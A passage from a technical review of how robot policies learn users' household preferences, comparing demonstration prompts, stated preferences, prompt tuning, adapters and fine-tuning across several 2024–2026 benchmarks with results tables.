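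The main experiments leave out the action level. Xu and colleagues explain that direct imitation can't satisfy preferences at the other two levels, which makes those levels a better test of inferring preferences through language. But excluding the action level also leaves out continuous preferences, such as water temperature and slice thickness, which are the most likely to be hard to specify in words.

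The score is the edit distance between the model's plan and the script's, so lower is better. Unlike the planner's order score, it isn't divided by plan length. The script's plans average 15.80 actions at the option level and 35.87 at the sequence level, so a model that always returned an empty plan would average those scores.

| Planning error | Demonstrations alone | Stated preference | True preference | Empty plan |
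|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, option level | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 | 15.80 |
| GPT-5.5, sequence level | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 | 35.87 |
| GPT-5.5, overall | 14.00 | 7.45 | 4.96 | 25.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, overall | 16.62 | 8.43 | 5.20 | 25.84 |
| ViViT, overall | 24.76 | – | – | 25.84 |

GPT-5.5 received each demonstration as an exact text log of actions and objects. Gemini received frames from the video.

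Having GPT-5.5 state the inferred preference first cut its overall error by almost half. Giving it the true preference removed another 2.49 edits, which is the error caused by choosing the wrong preference. This is also the most that a user could reduce the error by correcting the stated preference before the robot acts, although the experiments didn't include such corrections.

The remaining 4.96 edits are planning errors, nearly all at the sequence level. Some may not violate the user's preference. "Wash before cooking" sets the order of two jobs, but the script's plan has about 36 actions, so a plan can follow the preference and still differ from the script.

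These plans consist of named actions such as picking up an apple, and they don't show whether a robot could carry them out. Li and colleagues address that question with 312 manipulation tasks that state the preference in words.

ViViT, a video transformer without a language model, is the closest match to the prompted policies in earlier sections because it was trained to turn demonstrations into plans. Its error is barely lower than that of an empty plan. It named the right preference in 6.81% of cases with demonstrations and 6.77% without them, so it apparently did not use its prompt. But it is a poor stand-in for those policies, because it has only four layers and the description of its training mentions neither pairing across scenes nor a loss that penalises ignoring the prompt.

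### How much of the improvement comes from the words?

The prompt for planning from demonstrations alone doesn't mention preferences. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which they told the model to infer the preference but output only the plan.

| Planning error | No mention of preferences | Inferred silently | Stated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, option level | 8.72 | 4.56 | 4.28 |
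| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sequence level | 24.51 | 15.73 | 12.10 |
| Llama 3 8B, option level | 14.74 | 9.24 | 9.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, sequence level | 31.79 | 28.13 | 25.46 |

Gemini got more than three quarters of its overall improvement from inferring the preference without stating it. (The paper's main results list Gemini's sequence-level error with a stated preference as 12.57 instead of 12.10, which hardly changes this share.) At the option level, stating the preference made little difference to Gemini and slightly hurt Llama. It helped both models more at the sequence level, perhaps because a long plan gives a model more chances to miss a constraint. When Gemini planned directly from demonstrations of washing fruit before cutting it, it often left out the washing. It was much more likely to include that step when the rule was stated.

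The two-stage method has another advantage that has little to do with stating the preference in words. Its first prompt lists all the possible preferences and tells the model to choose one, whereas the prompt for direct planning has no list. Some of the fall from 14.00 to 7.45 could come from the list. A fairer test would give the list to both methods or to neither.

The list also limits what the results can show about unseen preferences. A user whose habit isn't on it can only get the nearest entry, much as even an ideal blend of trained preferences can only change their weights. A language model can, in principle, describe a habit that no researcher has listed. That ability may be the strongest reason for using words, but the experiment doesn't test it.

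The study also doesn't compare words with a learned embedding. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Gemini without training them on prompt-situation pairs. A policy trained on such pairs doesn't need a reminder that the user has a preference. The results are good evidence that current language models are worse at inferring a listed preference than at planning with it, at least for placements, but they don't show that a trained prompt encoder would do better if it produced a sentence.

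Researchers could make the missing comparison with the dishwasher simulator, because its script contains each user's preference and could print it as a sentence. They could then train two planners on the same sessions, one given an embedding and the other a sentence inferred from the demonstration, and test both on held-out preferences. In the laundry experiment, a policy instructed in words beat one prompted with a demonstration, but people supplied the words, so the robot didn't have to infer them.

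### How often is the stated preference right?

Xu and colleagues also scored the first stage on its own, with and without the three demonstrations.

| Correct preference named | GPT-5.5, from text logs | Gemini 3.1 Pro, from video |
|---|---|---|
| Option level, with demonstrations | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| Option level, without | 82.0% | 31.9% |
| Sequence level, with demonstrations | 78.0% | 52.1% |
| Sequence level, without | 18.7% | 14.3% |

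GPT-5.5 named the right option-level preference 82% of the time without any information about the user. The researchers attribute this to common sense about where things belong, and the list of answers presumably makes guessing easier, so high accuracy at this level is weak evidence that a model infers preferences from behaviour. The sequence level is a better test, because the demonstrations raised GPT-5.5's accuracy there by 59 percentage points. A language model can evidently recognise a person's order of work from three examples, provided it gets a clean log and a list of answers. With video, Gemini got almost half of the orders wrong.

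At the option level, GPT-5.5's planning error is higher than expected from its accuracy at naming the preference. When it names the true preference, its error should average only 0.14 edits, because its second-stage prompt is then the same as in the true-preference condition. For the overall average to be 2.41, the other 7.5% of cases would need about 30 edits each, nearly twice the length of a typical plan. Answers were scored on similarity of meaning as well as keywords, so some may have been marked correct despite being too general to plan from.

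As the number of demonstrations rose from one to two, three and five, both the choice of preference and the plan tended to improve, but by smaller and smaller amounts. EILEV, a model built to learn from first-person video, sometimes did worse with five.

### Do rules survive a change of scene?

A rule such as "wash fruit before cutting it" doesn't mention the room, which should help it transfer. Xu and colleagues compared queries that keep the room and objects of the demonstrations with queries that change them. At the sequence level, changing them lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy in naming the preference from 86.9% to 78.0%, and Gemini's from 68.2% to 52.1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that a preference no longer depends on appearance once it is put into words, while models that work from video partly tie it to the scene.

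All these models had to name the preference, so the test compares text logs with video as input and doesn't test whether a policy should use a rule or an embedding. The logs also omit the lighting and backgrounds that could mislead a video model. The pattern is also somewhat irregular, since EILEV lost only 4.8 points, fewer than GPT-5.5, although EILEV's accuracy was low to begin with. To test the claim about rules, researchers would have to compare planning error with and without a stated preference in both the old and the new scenes.

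### What changed since the 2025 version?

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences*, reported earlier results on the same benchmark.

| Overall planning error | Demonstrations alone | Stated preference | True preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2025 version | 20.04 | 9.34 | 6.21 |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 version | 14.00 | 7.45 | 4.96 |

Planning from demonstrations alone improved the most, so the benefit of stating the preference first fell from 10.70 edits to 6.55. Newer models may be inferring more of the preference without a separate stage. If that continues, the main advantage of a written rule will be that people can check it.

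The two versions used different procedures, though. In the first stage of the 2025 version, each demonstration came with the name of its preference, and the model had to name the preference in another recording. It could often succeed by copying the name from a similar example. In the second stage, the 2025 planner still received the demonstrations, whereas the 2026 planner receives only the stated preference. Yet the 2026 results for ViViT, EILEV, Llama 3 8B and the video model LLaVA-NeXT are identical to the 2025 ones. The repeated figures probably come from the older procedure, so they are hard to compare with GPT-5.5's.

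### Preferences that are hard to name

Words work less well for preferences about timing, force or style. A user may want a robot to hold a shirt a little more tightly while they fold it together, without knowing how many newtons that means. A demonstration contains the exact tension, but a language model that summarises it as "fold firmly" loses most of that information.

Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, combine words with an embedding. An encoder reduces each training demonstration to a single number $z$, and the policy receives this number along with the current state. The encoder and the policy train together on

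$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{bc} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\Big[\big(|z_i - z_j| - \beta\, d(\xi_i, \xi_j)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{bc}$ is the behaviour-cloning loss, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, and $d(\xi_i, \xi_j)$ is the average distance between two demonstrations at matching moments. The learned factor $\beta$ converts that distance to the scale of $z$. If one pair of folds differs twice as much as another pair, its $z$ values should be twice as far apart.

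The policy learns to predict the actions of the same demonstration that the encoder reads. A large embedding would encourage the policy to copy those actions, but $z$ is a single number, which can't store a list of moves. It can still capture the wrong difference. The distance $d$ compares whole states, so if the shirts lay in different places, $z$ might represent position instead of tightness.

At test time, a language model replaces the encoder. It receives the range of $z$, a description of the behaviour at each end and the user's request, and returns a value for $z$, so only the two extremes need labels. The researchers instruct the model to choose the middle for "moderate" and to move by 10 to 20% of the range for "slightly more", so its skill at interpolation comes partly from these instructions.

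Robledo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that wipes a table and a real arm that folds a T-shirt with a person. They collected 30 wiping demonstrations at five heights, where a lower hand presses harder, and 15 folding demonstrations at three levels of tightness. They also tested intermediate styles that no demonstration showed. TacStyle came closest to the requested style in both tasks. Policies conditioned directly on language did about as well when every training style had a label, but did worst when only the two extremes had one. Removing the distance term made little difference for wiping but a large one for folding.

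TacStyle had a clearer advantage on relative requests. Starting from the tightest fold, the researchers asked it five times for a slightly looser one, and its folds became looser step by step. The language-conditioned policies soon settled on one tightness, even when the request included a description of the previous fold. They also responded similarly to requests for tighter and looser folds, because their language encoder gave "more tightly" and "more loosely" similar vectors.

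The experiment tested new amounts of a familiar quality, so it doesn't show that a policy can follow a new kind of preference. A language model wrote the requests, and no users took part. TacStyle also doesn't infer anything from a user's demonstration, because Robledo and colleagues consider it impractical to ask for one just to communicate a style. But its encoder could accept one as input, so a user could show the robot a fold and then ask for it "a bit looser". This would combine the precision of a demonstration with a correction in words.

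A request such as "wipe firmly but slowly" needs at least two numbers, which TacStyle doesn't yet handle. The distance term alone would not make them understandable, because rotating a two-dimensional space leaves all the distances in it unchanged. Each number could mix force and speed, and a language model would then have no simple way to change the force without changing the speed.

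## What is gained by training on the new preference instead?

In the example with cups, glasses and bowls, a policy trained on two loading orders could hardly follow a user's third order, however many times she demonstrated it. Training on her sessions can remove that limit, because each gradient update raises the probability of the actions she took. The drawbacks depend largely on how much of the policy changes.

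*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports sizes for an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model trained on ten labelled images to detect unfamiliar kinds of objects.

| What changes | Numbers trained | Work for each new preference | Risk to other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the input | 0 | Record a demonstration | None once the prompt is gone |
| A prompt vector | About 7,000 | Record demonstrations and run gradient descent | None once the vector is gone |
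| A small adapter | About 11 to 175 million | The same, with more to store | Present while the adapter is attached |
| All the weights | 8 billion | The same, with much more memory | Lasting, unless someone keeps the old weights |

The usual adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Yang and Xu (2024) write it as $W = W_0 + AB$ in *Pre-trained Language Models Improve the Few-shot Prompt Ability of Decision Transformer*. Training freezes the original $d \times k$ matrix $W_0$ and changes only $A$ ($d \times r$) and $B$ ($r \times k$). With $d = k = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, it changes 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training all the weights of a large robot model takes data-centre-grade GPUs, according to *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

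### A second meaning of "learned prompt"

The Transformer Task Planner computes its embedding in one pass, $\gamma = \psi(\tau)$. Its encoder learned how to do this before the new user arrived. In prompt tuning, there is no such encoder. The prompt vectors $z$ start from some initial values, and gradient descent adjusts them to fit the new demonstrations $D_{\text{new}}$ while the policy $\pi$ stays frozen:

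$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_{(S,a)\in D_{\text{new}}} -\log \pi(a \mid S, z).$$

Prompt tuning and encoding the demonstration both add vectors to the input and leave the weights unchanged, so papers call both results a learned prompt. But prompt tuning trains its vectors for every new preference, which requires the demonstrator's actions, a loss and many passes through the network. This training can find vectors that the encoder would never have produced.

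Training on the new preference also gives up what the encoder learned from other people. The planner's encoder trained on pairs of different sessions, which taught it to keep habits and ignore the accidents of a single session. Gradient descent on one dishwasher session has only about 30 decisions to fit. If it tunes an embedding as large as the planner's, it can adjust 12,800 numbers to fit them, so it could easily store the accidents too.

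### Early comparisons with demonstrations

*Prompt Tuning with Diffusion for Few-Shot Pre-trained Policy Generalization* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of tuning on the Prompt Decision Transformer, using four simulated environments with new directions, speeds or target positions. The paper's method, Prompt Diffuser, trains a second network to generate a five-step prompt from random noise. One loss keeps the generated prompt similar to real recordings, and another rewards prompts that help the frozen policy predict the right actions. When the two losses conflict, the method removes the part of the second loss's gradient that would undo progress on the first.

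| Method | Numbers trained | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Random-quality demonstration as prompt | 0 | 385.9 |
| Expert demonstration as prompt | 0 | 445.3 |
| Soft prompt, tuned directly | About 240 | 431.6 |
| Adapter | About 13,500 | 412.7 |
| Prompt-Tuning DT, an earlier method | About 240 | 450.3 |
| All weights, few demonstrations | 13.7 million | 450.0 |
| Prompt Diffuser | 170,000 | 474.4 |
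| All weights, full data | 13.7 million | 496.6 |

In average return, giving the policy an expert demonstration without training came within 1% of fine-tuning all its weights on a few demonstrations. Prompt Diffuser did better, but about three quarters of its lead over the expert demonstration comes from one environment, in which a robot arm reaches for a target. The averages also mix returns on different scales, so they rank the methods only roughly.

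Prompt tuning didn't always remove the need for a good demonstration. On the task with different running speeds, Prompt-Tuning DT ended with a penalty of about 42 starting from an expert prompt and about 90 starting from a random one. The quality of the data used for tuning hardly mattered. Prompt Diffuser's penalty stayed between 32 and 35 in every case. Yang and Xu add that tuning a prompt at test time can work poorly when tasks are too similar. That is a concern for preferences, because two people's ways of loading a dishwasher differ less than most pairs of tasks.

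To test how much of a demonstration the policy needs, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning*, replaced it with the number or coordinates that define the task, such as the target speed. On a scale where an expert scores 100, this raised the score for picking and placing objects at new positions from 82.5 to 92.6. The numbers also did better than demonstrations on four other problems, but the margins were small compared with the variation between runs. On a more varied set of skills, demonstrations did better, scoring 63.1 against 57.9.

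Song and colleagues also tried another kind of learned prompt, training its vectors together with the policy on all the tasks and then freezing both. Adding these vectors to the task numbers raised the score on the varied skills to 74.6. On their own, the vectors did little better than no prompt (52.4 against 51.6 for picking and placing). This is to be expected, since the prompt is the same for every task and so can help a policy only with what tasks share, not with what a particular user wants.

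All of these tests changed the goal, but they suggest that a policy following a preference may do best with a direct statement of the few things that vary, if somebody knows what those are.

### Prompt tuning on larger robot models

In the object-detection test, a few tuned vectors matched the best adapter, which had about 24,000 times as many trained parameters. That adapter lowered the model's score on a separate test of visual questions by 35%, and the largest adapter lowered it by 56%. The tuned vectors didn't lower it, because they left the original model intact. A robot could also avoid the loss by detaching an adapter that it stores separately, so the loss matters most if the same adapter has to stay on for every job. However, the tuned vectors' scores varied by 20 to 28% between random starts.

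The same paper tried the method on a frozen robot policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, with ten demonstrations for each of three kitchen tasks. Vectors placed only at the start of the input gave 1.7% success. Adding vectors where they could reach the module that produces the movements let the policy match or beat a comparable adapter on two tasks it could barely do before. On the third task, which the policy could already do, the tuned vectors overrode the existing skill, while the adapter improved it. The third task is most like that of a household robot that already loads the dishwasher but whose user wants it loaded differently, though one case is limited evidence.

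*MAP-VLA* (2025) uses prompt tuning to build a library of prompts from demonstrations, one for each stage of a task, and retrieves them as a frozen policy runs. This might suit a long job in which different racks need different guidance. The prompt-tuning baseline in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) trains the output module as well as the prompt, so the policy isn't fully frozen.

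### One demonstration, used in two ways

The closest thing to a fair comparison between prompting and fine-tuning was done on new tasks. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners*, gave each method the same single demonstration of a new task, either as input or as training data. Their method, TabAct, turns each moment of the demonstration into a table row that pairs image features and the arm's position with the next eight actions. A network pretrained to fill in tables, without any robot data, then predicts the actions for the current scene.

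| Average success on new tasks | LIBERO | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, no demonstration | 26.7% | 2.4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, fine-tuned on one | 41.7% | 25.2% |
| GR00T N1.5, no demonstration | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| GR00T N1.5, fine-tuned on one | 40.7% | 43.5% |
| ContextFlow, one as prompt | 27.2% | 19.6% |
| TabAct, one as prompt | 62.7% | 49.3% |

Training on even one demonstration improved results by 15 to 43 percentage points here. Whether prompting beats fine-tuning depends on the prompted system. TabAct beat both fine-tuned policies on average, although the fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ led it by 56.9% to 42.2% on LIBERO's spatial tasks. ContextFlow lost to both fine-tuned policies. *ContextFlow* (2026) reports that the system matched fine-tuned models on new configurations, so its performance may depend on how far the test is from its training data.

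With five demonstrations, TabAct's average success rate on LIBERO rose to 81.3% without any training. The trade-off is speed during the run, since predicting eight actions takes almost a second on a high-end consumer graphics card. TabAct is an interesting candidate for following a user's preferences because it has no habits from robot training that could override them, but Xu, Cai and colleagues measured only whether it completed the task.

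Fine-tuning on so little data can also make a policy brittle. *RARA* (2026) reports that fine-tuning often works well in the demonstrated conditions but can distort what the policy learned in pretraining, which makes it perform worse elsewhere. RARA's method retrieves similar demonstrations from the pretraining data and limits how much the policy's internal representation of them changes during fine-tuning. Across 13 tasks, this raised the success rate of fine-tuning by 9.5 percentage points in familiar conditions and 13.6 in unfamiliar ones.

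### Training on preferences stated in words

The LIBERO-PeRM benchmark shows what fine-tuning can do when the goal is to learn an actual preference. It contains 312 tasks and 37 single preferences: eight about motion, 14 about skills and 15 user profiles. Li and colleagues label satisfaction with each run as 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and any run in which the robot fails the task counts as 0.

They tested six policies without preference training. The best, $\pi_{0.5}$, completed 97.6% of tasks when no preference applied. With skill preferences, it completed every task but scored only 25% on satisfaction, the same as if every run were labeled ¼. They then trained adapters for $\pi_{0.5}$ in three ways: on preference tasks alone, on a mixture of preference and ordinary tasks, and on ordinary tasks followed by preference tasks.

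| Satisfaction, except in the last row | Untuned | Preferences only | Mixed | In sequence | Preferences only, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 24.4% | 85.4% | 66.1% | 67.4% | 43.4% |
| Skill | 25.0% | 76.7% | 89.3% | 72.1% | 26.9% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 85.2% | 91.3% | 81.0% | 20.6% |
| Success when no preference applies | 97.6% | – | 91.0% | 52.3% | – |

Fine-tuning clearly taught the policy these preferences in familiar scenes, but the last row shows that it can harm other behaviour. When the policy was trained on ordinary tasks first and preferences second, it then failed almost half of the ordinary tasks. Mixing the two kinds of data largely prevented this, but the policy followed motion preferences less well. A household would therefore have to keep the old training data and reuse it each time somebody new arrives.

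In new layouts, satisfaction with skills and profiles fell almost to the untuned level, mostly because the policy failed so many tasks. Over all preferences, it completed 37.5% of its runs in new layouts and had a satisfaction score of 28.4%, so a completed run scored about 0.76 on average, compared with 0.97 in familiar layouts. The policy still followed much of the preference when it completed a task, although those runs may have been the easy ones.

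The policy learned preferences in familiar scenes at every amount of data that Li and colleagues tried, so their results don't show the minimum needed. With 2,250 demonstrations in total, spreading them across five layouts worked better than using two. Adding matching tasks without a preference also helped, probably because it separated the preference from the scene. More data improved performance in new layouts, but success stayed limited when the task changed as well.

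Training takes a lot of data and computing for one household. The benchmark has more than 100 demonstrations per task on average, and the training recipe calls for about 45,000 steps on eight GPUs for every 4,000 demonstrations. A single user's preference would need far less than all 37 did, but the study didn't measure how much less.

Recordings of real people combine several habits, and fine-tuning didn't separate them. After training on preference A alone and on A and B together, the policy scored 0% on satisfaction when asked for B alone, though it completed 37.5% of the tasks.

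### Keeping control of a preference during fine-tuning

Suppose a robot already follows "grasp low" and "grasp high" on familiar tasks and now has to learn a new task from demonstrations that include both grasps but don't label them. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, found that ordinary fine-tuning on these demonstrations nearly erases the robot's response to the command. As with pooled demonstrations, one instruction now has two correct actions.

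Their remedy has two stages. In the first, one model learns from labelled demonstrations both to act on a stated preference and to recognise the preference in a recording. The demonstrations covered eight tasks for each pair of preferences, with 100 demonstrations of each preference per task. In the second stage, a frozen copy of this model labels 100 demonstrations of the new task, and the policy trains on those demonstrations for 1,500 steps, with the labels included in its instructions.

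Over five pairs of preferences, such as a narrow or wide path around an obstacle, the recogniser labelled 96.4% of the new demonstrations correctly. A general vision-language model labelled 51.8% correctly, close to chance. Preference following rose from 59.4% with naive fine-tuning to 83.8%, while task success hardly changed. (The paper's abstract gives 84.8%, which doesn't match its table.) On a real robot, preference following rose from 21 to 37 of 40 runs.

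| Preference following on a new task | Placement | Grasp height |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the new task | 80% | 88% |
| After training without labels | 52% | 50% |
| After training with shuffled labels | 50% | 55% |
| After training with the recogniser's labels | 83% | 90% |
| After training with true labels | 98% | 96% |

The first row involves no training on the new task, yet the preference had already transferred. Fine-tuning mainly helped with the task itself. With the recogniser's labels, success rose from 67% to 86% for placement and from 85% to 95% for grasp height. The gaps between the last two rows are hard to interpret. The recogniser made no mistakes on grasp height, so both policies trained on the same labels there, yet they differed by six points. Variation between training runs could explain this gap, and perhaps part of the 15-point gap on placement.

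The method assumes a fixed set of preferences. Each must have a name and labelled examples from other tasks, and the new demonstrations must show it. Like a prompt encoder, the recogniser infers a preference from a demonstration, but it can only choose from the existing labels, so a user who wants a third kind of grasp gets one of the two already defined.

### What would a direct comparison look like?

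None of these experiments compares prompting with training on the same new preferences.

| | Demonstration as prompt | Training on the new data | Preference absent from earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, new goals |
| Xu, Cai and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, new tasks |
| Li and colleagues | No | Yes | Probably |
| Hong and colleagues | No | Yes | No, new tasks |
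| Transformer Task Planner | Yes | No | Yes |

The dishwasher simulator could fill the gap. Researchers would train one planner on several hundred preferences and hold out a few dozen at different distances from the trained ones. For each new preference, they would provide one, two, five or 20 sessions, and every method would start from the same weights and use the same sessions:

- The planner receives the sessions as its prompt.
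- Gradient descent adjusts only the embedding, starting from the one that the encoder computed.
- Gradient descent trains a small adapter.
- Gradient descent trains all the weights.

Training on a single session leaves no spare data for deciding when to stop, so the researchers would have to choose the number of steps beforehand, using other preferences. A prompted planner would also have to use that session as both the prompt and the target, which teaches it to copy. The one-session comparison should therefore include a version that trains without a prompt.

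The researchers would then have each method load new sets of dishes, and would score order and packing separately. They would also retest the preferences from the original training to measure what the planner had forgotten, and record the time from the first demonstration to the first usable run.

The second method, adjusting only the embedding, would help explain a failure. If it works as well as training all the weights, the decoder could already load in the new order, but the encoder had produced the wrong embedding from the demonstration. More varied training prompts might fix that. If only training the weights helps, the decoder had never learned to load in that order, and a better embedding wouldn't have been enough.
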